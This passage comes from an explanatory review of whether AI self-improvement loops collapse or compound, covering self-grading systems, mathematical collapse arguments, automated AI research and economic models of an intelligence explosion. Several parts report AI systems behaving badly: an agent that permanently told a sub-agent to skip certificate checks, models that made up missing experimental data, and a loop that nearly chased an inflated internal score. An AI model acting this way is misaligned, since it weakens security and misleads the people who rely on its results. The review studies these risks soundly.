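The researchers tested whether these invalid questions caused any of the damage. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid ones repaired. The first averaged 46.5 on mathematics tests and the second 49.9. So invalid questions explain part of the decline, though a stronger model made the repairs.

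The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the Challenger could avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing. The penalty system counted the most common type as 22 separate groups. This is diversity collapse in the tasks, and a solver trained on them gets little practice with other types of problem.

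### Can the judge improve too?

Two results suggest that updating the judge along with the model may not remove any limit a fixed judge places on the loop. R-Zero does this in a weak sense, since each new Solver supplies the votes for the next round, and its record over ten rounds is evidence against the approach. Shafayat and colleagues also found that training was more stable with votes from the original model than with constantly updated ones. In both cases, though, the grader only reflected the model's current answers and was not trained to judge better.

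*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of self-grading. Its system adds a separate Judge to the Challenger and Solver, and retrains the Judge every round. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it, rather than from its own scores. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, the system splits a task into parts, has the Solver answer each part, and combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

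With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on tasks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4 over ten rounds. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it rose from 9.6 to 20.8. Both scores were still rising when the experiment ended, whereas R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same comparison. A version with a frozen Judge matched these gains for three rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect once the Solver had learned everything the Judge could recognize.

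The Judge, however, began as an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained to predict which answers are better. The version that kept this Judge frozen achieved about 82% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a good outside judge, and retraining it added the rest. The benefit from retraining was still growing at round ten, so it matters for a long loop.

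Li and colleagues also built R-Quest, a system that lasted ten rounds. It first trains the Solver to recognize invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, and reuses some of those labelled examples in every later round. To limit repetition, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch. R-Quest finished 5.75 points above the starting model, with its best score in the last round. Here too, the loop had help from a stronger system and kept some of that help in its training data. This is practical for a small model, but the most capable model would have no stronger one to provide that help.

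Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can train its own verifier without the same circularity reappearing elsewhere. In J-Zero, the circularity moved into the assumption about which answer in each pair is better. To test that assumption, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, to compare the answers. The Solver's answers beat the Challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. The combined answers won only 21% of their comparisons in the first round, so most of those labels trained the Judge to prefer the worse answer. From the fourth round on, they won more than half, and eventually 70% to 80%. The system got through its early rounds because the Solver-Challenger pairs were reliable then and the Judge was already competent. A loop that had to build its judge from scratch would have had only the reliable pairs.

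## Does the mathematics of collapse rule out recursive self-improvement?

Experiments that last ten or forty rounds can't show that every self-improvement loop must fail, but a proof might. The strongest published attempt at such a proof is Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. In the February 2026 version, Zenil argues that an AI that stops relying on outside information must decay. By September, the paper had two more authors and a new title, *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In that version, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) call two earlier formulations too strong and defend a narrower claim.

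### The February argument

Zenil treats the model in generation $t$ as a probability distribution $Q_t$ and the truth as a fixed distribution $P$. Each new model learns from a mixture of the two:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the share of external signal. At $\alpha_t = 1$ the new model learns only from outside, and at $\alpha_t = 0$ it learns only from its predecessor. The argument then runs as follows:

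1. A generative model learns by matching the distribution of its training data.
2. As $\alpha_t$ goes to zero, finite sampling wears away the model's diversity, and its average drifts because nothing pulls it back towards $P$.
3. A system that improves itself autonomously takes less and less from outside, so its $\alpha_t$ goes to zero.

A fully autonomous system of this kind therefore cannot keep improving. The loss of diversity is the same genetic drift seen in simple resampling. This statistical result becomes a claim about the singularity only when combined with the premise that the system is fully autonomous.

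In passages quoted in Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, Zenil himself writes that his results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". If $\alpha_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, the pull towards $P$ continues. He also exempts systems with fixed axioms, externally defined objectives or "invariant verifiers". A learned judge that changes along with the model is not invariant in this sense, but a proof checker is, so the February theorem never covered a loop with an exact checker.

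Later coverage dropped these conditions. In April 2026 Hackaday used the word "inevitable" in its headline. One blog post went further and announced a formal proof that recursive self-improvement is "mathematically impossible". Web Directions criticises the post, saying the theorem describes "a system nobody is building". That is roughly right for pure imitation, but R-Zero, which writes its own questions and grades its own answers, comes fairly close to a closed loop.

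### A vanishing share can be enough

The February version asked for an external share that never falls below some fixed level. A few lines of algebra show that this is more than the loop needs. Subtract $P$ from both sides of the mixing equation:

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P)$$

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by $1-\alpha_t$. After $t$ rounds the gap is

$$(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})\,(Q_0 - P)$$

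The product $\beta_t$ of the factors in front of $(Q_0 - P)$ depends on the whole history of $\alpha$, not just its limit. Because $1-x \le e^{-x}$, $\beta_t$ is at most $e^{-(\alpha_0+\dots+\alpha_{t-1})}$. The gap therefore closes if the sum of the shares grows without limit, even if the shares shrink towards zero. If the sum stays finite and no share equals 1, part of the original error never disappears.

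Zenil and colleagues compare two schedules. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, the factor for round $s$ is $(s+1)/(s+2)$, and neighbouring terms cancel:

$$\beta_t = \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

The model converges to $P$. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, the factor for round $s$ is $(s+1)(s+3)/(s+2)^2$. Similar cancelling leaves

$$\beta_t = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

which falls towards one half and stops there. The table adds a loop with a constant 1% external share for comparison.

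| Rounds | Gap left, constant 1% | Gap left, $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$ | Gap left, $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Both shrinking schedules have an early advantage, since they take half and a quarter of their first update from outside. But in the successful schedule, the external share has fallen to 0.1% by round 1,000, and the model is still getting closer to the truth.

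### Sampling noise

The mixing equation assumes unlimited samples. If round $t$ has only $N_t$ samples, sampling adds new noise while the external share $\alpha_t$ removes old error. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still goes to zero if $N_t\alpha_t$, the average number of outside examples in a round, also grows without limit. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$ and $N_t = (t+2)^2$, that average is $t+2$, so around round 1,000 the loop trains on about a thousand outside examples out of a million. The number of outside examples keeps rising even as their share falls, as in the example from Bakshi and Chakraborty.

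If the sample size stays fixed, the February argument is correct. Take a learner that copies frequencies, draws many samples per round and discards its old data. If each round includes on average $m$ outside examples, the loop eventually keeps a fraction of about

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the true diversity. Ten outside examples per round preserve 95% of it, and one preserves 67%. One outside example every hundred rounds preserves only 2%. As the supply dries up, diversity goes to zero.

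So a training loop must decay if it throws away old data, never enlarges its samples and lets the supply of outside data run out. Whoever runs the training can change any of these conditions, and a capable system in charge of its own training would have an obvious reason to do so.

### Loops with a memory

In Zenil's equation, old data affects later training only through the current model. The accumulate regime keeps the old data itself, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed for linear regression that error then stays bounded, even though the share of real data falls as $1/n$.

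In both this result and the $1/(t+2)$ schedule, the real share falls roughly as one over the number of rounds. But in Zenil's recursion, new draws from $P$ keep arriving and pull the model towards the truth, while the accumulate regime adds no new real data to correct it. The model moves less each round, settles near the first model's estimate and keeps that estimate's mistakes.

The two protections can also work together. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a loop that keeps all its data and also receives some fresh real data, mixed in with the synthetic data and unlabelled. The model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch that arrives in round $t$, and $w_t$ that batch's share of all the data so far. The model converges to the truth exactly when

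$$\sum_t r_t\,w_t = \infty$$

With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$. Any constant real share, however small, is then enough, and so is one that shrinks like $1/\log t$. A share that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is not enough, even though the total number of fresh real examples still grows without limit, because they arrive too slowly to outweigh the older synthetic data.

Failing this test has fairly mild consequences. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the variance of the estimated average never exceeds twice its first-round value, whatever the mixture. They use "collapse" to mean that the model never reaches the truth, not that it breaks down.

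A guarantee of eventual convergence can still be worthless in practice if convergence is too slow. Turgeman and Tirer's theory gives the best possible rate as long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, but convergence slows beyond that point. A calculation from their model, with a constant real share $r$ below one half, gives a squared error of the average that falls roughly as $t^{-2r}$. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as many rounds with a real share of 10%, and about $10^{15}$ times as many with 1%, compared with twice as many for real data alone. Turgeman and Tirer see the slowdown as a reason to keep working on tools that detect generated data.

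Bell curves and regression may not be typical cases. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove in *When Models Don't Collapse* that, under standard statistical assumptions, a loop with accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the fraction of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases outside those assumptions where models collapse arbitrarily quickly, even with the original data still in the training set. Nobody has shown which of these results applies to large neural networks, so the case for accumulating data in language models rests mainly on experiments.

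### Autonomy is not isolation

The premise about autonomy conflates needing no help from people with receiving no information from outside the system. A system can have either property without the other.

Some AI systems could operate without any human data and still detect their errors. A chess program that learns by playing against itself needs no human games, and the rules, which it can't change, determine who won. A coding system can rewrite its own programs without supervision and use a clock to measure whether they run faster. A laboratory robot could choose its experiments and read the instruments without human help.

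Zenil and colleagues accept this in the September version. They now distinguish autonomy from "endogenisation", which means that the training targets, the evidence and the evaluators all come from the same family of models, and only endogenisation closes the loop.

They also point out that $\alpha_t$, the external share of samples, is a poor measure of external signal. If a model trains only on its own proofs that a checker has approved, $\alpha_t$ is zero because the model wrote all the training text. But the checker may have rejected 95% of what the model wrote, and that filtering is an external signal. Conversely, a large supply of human text raises $\alpha_t$ but adds little signal if it repeats what the model already knows.

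Without this premise, the theorem applies only to systems that cut themselves off, not to self-improving AI in general. Someone can predict an intelligence explosion without expecting the AI to do that.

### What the data-processing inequality limits

Another route to an impossibility proof goes through information theory. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Suppose $X$ is some unknown feature of the world, $D$ is the data a system has about it, and $Y$ is anything the system computes from that data. The data-processing inequality is

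$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;D)$$

No amount of processing adds information about the source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. If $Z_t$ is the model in round $t$ and nothing enters from outside, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

so the model can never learn more about $X$ than it knew at the start. They go on to call collapse the predicted outcome of such a loop. The inequality by itself allows a loop that stands still and loses nothing. The losses come from finite samples and imperfect training, and the inequality puts no number on them.

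An external signal $S$, such as a test result, raises the limit:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term measures the information in the signal that the model does not already contain. Li and colleagues add that the signal must not simply follow the model. In one experiment, they repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts. It rejected more answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the answers had not changed.

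The inequality is an obstacle when the missing information is about the world. If nobody has run a drug trial, and nothing in the training data bears on its result, a model can't learn the result by rewriting that data. But much useful work consists of finding out what existing information implies, and the inequality doesn't prevent a model from doing that.

Zenil and colleagues give a small example. Take a list of $n$ positions with a single 1 hidden among zeros. The list determines the position of the 1 completely, so it contains $\log_2 n$ bits about it. A searcher who has time to look at only $b$ positions gets, on average,

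$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits. With 1,024 positions the list always contains 10 bits. A searcher who checks half of it gets 5.5 of them, and one who checks none gets nothing. More work yields more knowledge from data that never changes.

Mathematics is the extreme case, because the axioms and rules of inference determine every theorem, so a proof adds no information in Shannon's sense. A program that applied the rules in every possible order would eventually reach every provable statement without further input, but it would take far too long to be useful. A model that trains on its own checked proofs can get better at choosing which steps to try, and so reach theorems that blind search would not have reached in time. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it doesn't limit this kind of progress. In 2024, one of the systems that Li and colleagues cite reached silver-medal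 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a verifier.

Researchers disagree about how to describe such gains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power, and blames the usual theory for suggesting that synthetic data has no value. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) more cautiously says that computation makes hidden structure explicit without changing the total amount of information. Zenil and colleagues also describe the gain as access to information rather than creation of it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "information", since all three agree that a limited learner can get more out of the same data by computing more.

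The September version's other correction concerns Zenil's proposed way out of collapse, a preference for explanations that correspond to short programs, as in Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that weights every possible program by its length). An earlier formulation treated this preference as an escape from the data-processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues now say that it is not an escape. The preference affects which explanations a limited search finds first, and a short explanation can still be wrong.

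No one yet knows how far a system could improve by reasoning more about what people already know. The existing evidence about any part of the world is finite, so at some point the system would need new observations.

### Imitation supplies no direction

What survives of the argument is a claim about imitation. Suppose the current model is $Q$, and a successor $R$ trains on unlimited samples from it. The successor's average loss is

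$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\left[-\log R(X)\right] = H(Q) + D(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ depends only on the current model, so the successor can't change it. The divergence $D(Q\,\|\,R)$ is never negative and equals zero only when $R = Q$. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and a larger network or a better optimiser only makes the copy more accurate.

Real training uses finite samples, so the successor does differ from its predecessor, but sampling error doesn't tend to make it better. Sumit and colleagues reach the same result by calculating that the average update in a single training step is zero. The claim also applies to loops that don't decay, so a developer who prevents collapse completely has only kept the model as good as it was.

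This objection to self-improving AI is solid but narrow, because it no longer applies once the loop includes almost any form of selection. If a filter gives output $x$ the weight $w(x)$, the successor's target becomes proportional to $w(x)\,Q(x)$, and the optimum is no longer a copy of the current model. Zenil and colleagues seem right to reply that the filter then counts as part of the learning system, and that any improvement comes from the filter rather than from imitation.

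But a filter doesn't need outside information. Majority voting uses only the model's own answers, and it roughly doubled accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments before training collapsed. So the identity doesn't prove that every closed loop stands still. A model that grades itself moves towards the answers it already favours, which helps as long as those answers tend to be right.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the claim with an experiment. They built a library of 11,250 rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and picked 48 as targets. The learner saw the first eight digits of a target's sequence and then went through 14 rounds. In the closed loop, it added one of its own predictions to its evidence each round. In two other loops, it received one true digit per round. One loop supplied the digit at a random undecided position, and the other at the position where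 the learner's leading candidate rules disagreed most.

| What the learner added each round | Accuracy on a 64-digit continuation | Rules recovered exactly | Average rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | – |
| A true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| A true digit where it was least certain | 100% | 100% | 5.04 |

In every loop, the learner chose a rule that fit all the evidence it had accepted, so checking that fit alone could not have shown that the closed loop's accuracy was stuck near chance.

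The experiment is a clear illustration but weak evidence, because its design almost determines the outcome. If each digit splits the library's rules evenly, eight digits leave about 44 candidates, and identifying one of them takes five or six well-chosen digits, close to the 5.04 rounds measured. Zenil and colleagues call the source of the true digits a verifier, but it supplies answers, whereas a proof checker would only accept or reject them, so the result is more about fresh data than about checking.

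### When nothing fixed defines success

Defenders of the objection have a better argument than the one about $\alpha_t$. Most loops that clearly work have a fixed standard of success, such as the rules of chess or the axioms of a proof checker. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires improvement across many fields, including in the methods used to recognise improvement, and nobody can write down a fixed test for that in advance.

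Zenil and colleagues worry most that a system that revises its own evaluator may score better only because the evaluator has become easier to satisfy. A system doing science has to choose what to measure, and it could choose experiments that would never count against the theory it already favours. Even a perfect proof checker doesn't help if the formal statement it checks doesn't express the claim that needed proving. They suspect that keeping the evaluation independent could be harder than producing candidate improvements.

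Handing the evaluation to another model may not solve this. The same paper tested 26 language-model checkpoints on simple digit sequences and compared the parts of their predictions that no mixture of its reference rules could explain. These parts were more alike for models from the same family (a correlation of 0.47) than for those from different families (0.29). An evaluator related to the generator may therefore share some of its mistakes. This test was chosen after a related one had found no family effect, and the paper describes it as exploratory, so it deserves limited weight.

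In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also note that even the most sophisticated self-modifying systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (an agent that rewrites its own code), depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. They prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible self-modification.

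The undecidability result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers still test the programs they write. Similarly, a self-improving system would need to recognise enough good changes, but it could miss many others.

Zhang and colleagues also revive an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines below a critical complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it each machine could build a more capable one and the process could become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues propose that language models face a similar threshold, and judge that the models haven't crossed it. But they offer the threshold as a hypothesis and have no measure of the relevant complexity.

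The main reply to the worry about evaluators is that human science never had a fixed one. Scientists replaced their instruments, their standards of proof and their ideas of what needed explaining, and they still made progress because experiments kept contradicting their expectations. Zenil and colleagues grant that a machine could do the same. They also describe a feedback loop that plain self-training lacks, in which a more capable system designs more informative experiments and so improves its own evidence. A commenter on the Hackaday article argued similarly that the Sun will look the same however much AI text fills the internet, but that learning from the world is slow.

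The September version gives little reason to expect today's leading systems to stall. According to its abstract, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra already include some of the symbolic computation it recommends and no longer count as purely statistical. Zenil and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such systems can reliably judge their own progress across changing fields. They also say that a system would prove them wrong if it only matched distributions, had no independent evaluation, and still kept making discoveries that outside tests confirmed.

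## Does the result carry over to AI systems that do AI research?

The argument from model collapse assumes that a self-improving AI has to learn from its own output. An AI that does AI research may not have to, because it can pass on a method to its successor, such as a faster algorithm or a better training recipe. Resampling a dataset loses rare examples, and copying a method doesn't cause that kind of loss.

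In a research loop, an AI proposes a change, tests the changed version against the current one, and keeps the change if the result is better. The next system includes these improvements and may propose further changes. The test result is an external signal even if no person looks at it.

Anthropic runs a small version of this loop whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup is so large partly because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

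### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used the same kind of search on infrastructure Google depends on. A language model edits programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. According to Chen and colleagues, its discoveries include faster code for matrix multiplication, better scheduling in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. They consider it the clearest existing case of AI output feeding back into AI development. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that one of the gains was a 1% cut in the time it takes to train a large language model.

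That is a small improvement. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time. But the gains add up because later cuts don't undo earlier ones, and the process doesn't decay the way an imitation loop does. The long-term effect depends on whether later cuts come faster, because better models are searching for them, or slower, because the easy ones have already been found. Later systems also work more directly on the training process. Chen and colleagues describe one that searches for new reinforcement-learning rules for language models, the family of rules that includes GRPO.

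### Four rounds of research without people

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, automated a much larger piece of AI development. Their system post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model performs tasks. The goal was to do well in a public NVIDIA contest in which models solve logic puzzles on topics such as equations and bit manipulation. People wrote and checked the starting code, then took no part in four rounds of research lasting several weeks.

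In each round, eight AI agents received identical copies of that code. One ran it as a baseline to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. Another agent summarised the results, and a policy agent rewrote the instructions for the next round. Every round started from the original code and model, so written findings and instructions carried over between rounds but trained weights did not.

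| Round | Main approach | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

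The search nearly went in the wrong direction in the third round. The model had always looked weak on equations, and the agents found ways to raise its internal equation score from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall development score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In another test, an agent gave equations less weight in training, which lowered the internal equation score but not the leaderboard score. The policy agent concluded that the development score was no longer a reliable guide, and it asked for changes in the next round that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal score.

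Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system, and Chen and colleagues call it the first sign from the field that a loop can escape a corrupted measure of progress. But people deserve part of the credit, because they had written rules that the agents could not edit. These rules made the leaderboard the final authority and required the policy agent to watch the gap between the leaderboard and development scores. If the system had had only the development score, it would have recorded round three as its greatest success.

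The evidence comes from a single campaign, and the last round gained only 0.01. The system also used the leaderboard to choose between recipes, so the final score does not come from a fully held-out test. The process was not recursive either, because the model the system trained did not become the researcher in the next round.

An earlier version of the system failed. Its specialised agents handed unfinished work to one another, as members of a human team might. Shi and colleagues think that unnoticed variation built up with each handover until nobody could tell which change had caused which result. This buildup is similar to what happens in the replace regime. Restarting from fixed code removed the problem.

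### How decay could return

A research loop can still pass damage on to its successors. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Researchers added test tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had approved. In response, the first agent gave the second a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tests. A person would have to look for such an instruction, but finding and deleting it would be easier than restoring lost rare items to a model's weights.

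Experiments provide an external signal only if the system runs them and accurately reports the results. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which the only correct response is to admit failure. Seven leading models failed to do so in 34.2% of cases. When the data for a task was missing, all seven made some up, differing only in whether they disclosed it. A research loop that accepted invented results would be learning from its own output.

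Something closer to model collapse could happen across a whole field. Published research contains too many positive results, because failed experiments often go unreported. Chen and colleagues describe a risk that AI systems doing research will learn from this distorted record, propose hypotheses that fit it, and add papers that distort it further. Nobody has yet measured this effect.

The choice of research questions is harder to check than the answers. A system could measure everything honestly and still spend years on a question that no longer matters. Anthropic tested a small part of the judgement needed to choose well, using 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Claude models suggested a next step, and another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion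 from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked those moments because they contained human mistakes, which gave the models an advantage. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge also came from the same family as the models it assessed, so it may share their blind spots, as in self-grading. Models do no better at screening whole projects. According to Chen and colleagues, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness.

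### How much checking is enough?

According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has worked out the smallest amount of external signal that can sustain improvement. The problem is easier in the mixing models where outside data could shrink towards nothing, because the outside source supplies samples of a fixed truth and the loop only has to stay close to it. A research loop has to repeatedly distinguish a better system from a slightly worse one.

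How many experiments that takes depends on the size of the improvement compared with the noise. Suppose that repeated training runs of the same recipe give scores with standard deviation $s$, and that a new recipe truly raises the score by $\delta$. If a researcher trains $n$ models with each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For the improvement to be twice that error, the researcher needs

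$$n = \frac{8s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each recipe. An improvement as large as the noise takes 8 runs, one half as large takes 32, and one a tenth as large takes 800. So if the remaining improvements get smaller, the cost of recognising each one rises steeply, even if the AI thinks of them for free.

Tiny models train in minutes, so 800 runs may be feasible. Shi and colleagues point out that at 30 billion parameters, every repeat is another full training run. They estimate that execution costs very roughly a thousand times as much as it does for the small experiments used in most earlier work on automated research. By their second round, chance variation was already large enough to make small gains untrustworthy.

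Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but the results may not carry over. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

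Human checking can also fall behind. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every change. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

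The objection to self-improving AI therefore becomes that checking limits progress, rather than that the data degrades. This objection is harder to answer, because storing old data doesn't reduce the resources that experiments need. It is also a weaker claim, since it implies only that progress will slow or drift where checks are poor, not that a loop must decay. The original argument was attractive mainly because it needed no forecast, whereas the new one requires forecasting the resources experiments will need and how much they will reveal.

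### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

Economists have studied a version of this bottleneck. If AI can do a researcher's work, then thinking becomes plentiful, but testing ideas still takes computing power. Whitfill and Wu ask how far one can replace the other. Let $K$ be the computing power available for research and $L$ the amount of research labour, human or AI. With equal weights on the two, their measure of effective research effort is

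$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments if $\sigma$ is above 1, but progress requires both inputs if it is below 1. In the table, computing power stays fixed as the number of researchers increases.

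| Research labour, compared with the start | Research effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Research effort if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, an unlimited AI workforce can only double the research effort. An explosion driven by software alone would then require each discovery to make further proportional gains easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because under that condition a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion too. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

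They estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by comparing how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed. The first estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. The second was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

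The two estimates use the same data but count experiments differently. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The second counts how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest ones. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as computing power got cheaper.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That figure came from a report about OpenAI in 2024, but a later estimate for the same company and year is that 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and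 colleagues, 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. A newer model of a software-driven explosion, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), omits the bottleneck in experiments.

### A threshold for compounding

Cunningham and colleagues study when AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stayed fixed. They multiply three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort rises with more capable AI, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

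They estimate from past data that the first response is about 1 and the last is about 6.5, measuring capability on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The remaining response must then exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 16 points below Opus 4.8, and AI gave researchers little or no measurable help at that time. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also expect the newest points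 to add more to productivity than the first ones, so the 9% figure, which is an average over more than a year, doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, has a similar condition with a separate term for checking. Let $a$ be the amount by which a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $h$ the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if

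$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h} > 1$$

If $a$ is 0.3, $h$ is 0.1 and half of the benefit gets through, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and gains compound. If AI produces so many ideas that reviewers fall behind and only 30% of the benefit gets through, $\mathcal{R}$ drops to 0.9 and the effect of each gain fades. In the basic model, buying more computing power speeds up progress but doesn't bring $\mathcal{R}$ back above 1, whereas better checking can.

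Slow checks also limit the speed of a loop that has crossed the threshold. If a gain takes time $\tau$ to pass through development and return as better research, its effect can't grow faster than about $\ln(\mathcal{R})/\tau$, however fast the rest of the work becomes. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and a delay of half a year, the effect takes at least ten months to double. Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative values because nobody has measured $\chi$ or $a$ directly. The condition is most useful for identifying what AI companies would need to measure.

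### How fast do people expect it to go?

Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which it considers unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people still choose the directions and judge the results, which is the outcome Anthropic thinks the evidence supports. Or AI might build its own successors, at a rate limited by the available computing power.

The company mainly argues that AI research is mostly routine work, where researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI would speed up research a great deal even if it never acquired good judgement about what to study. Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and everything else becomes instantaneous, research goes at most 20 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments, which AI can't remove just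 by working faster.

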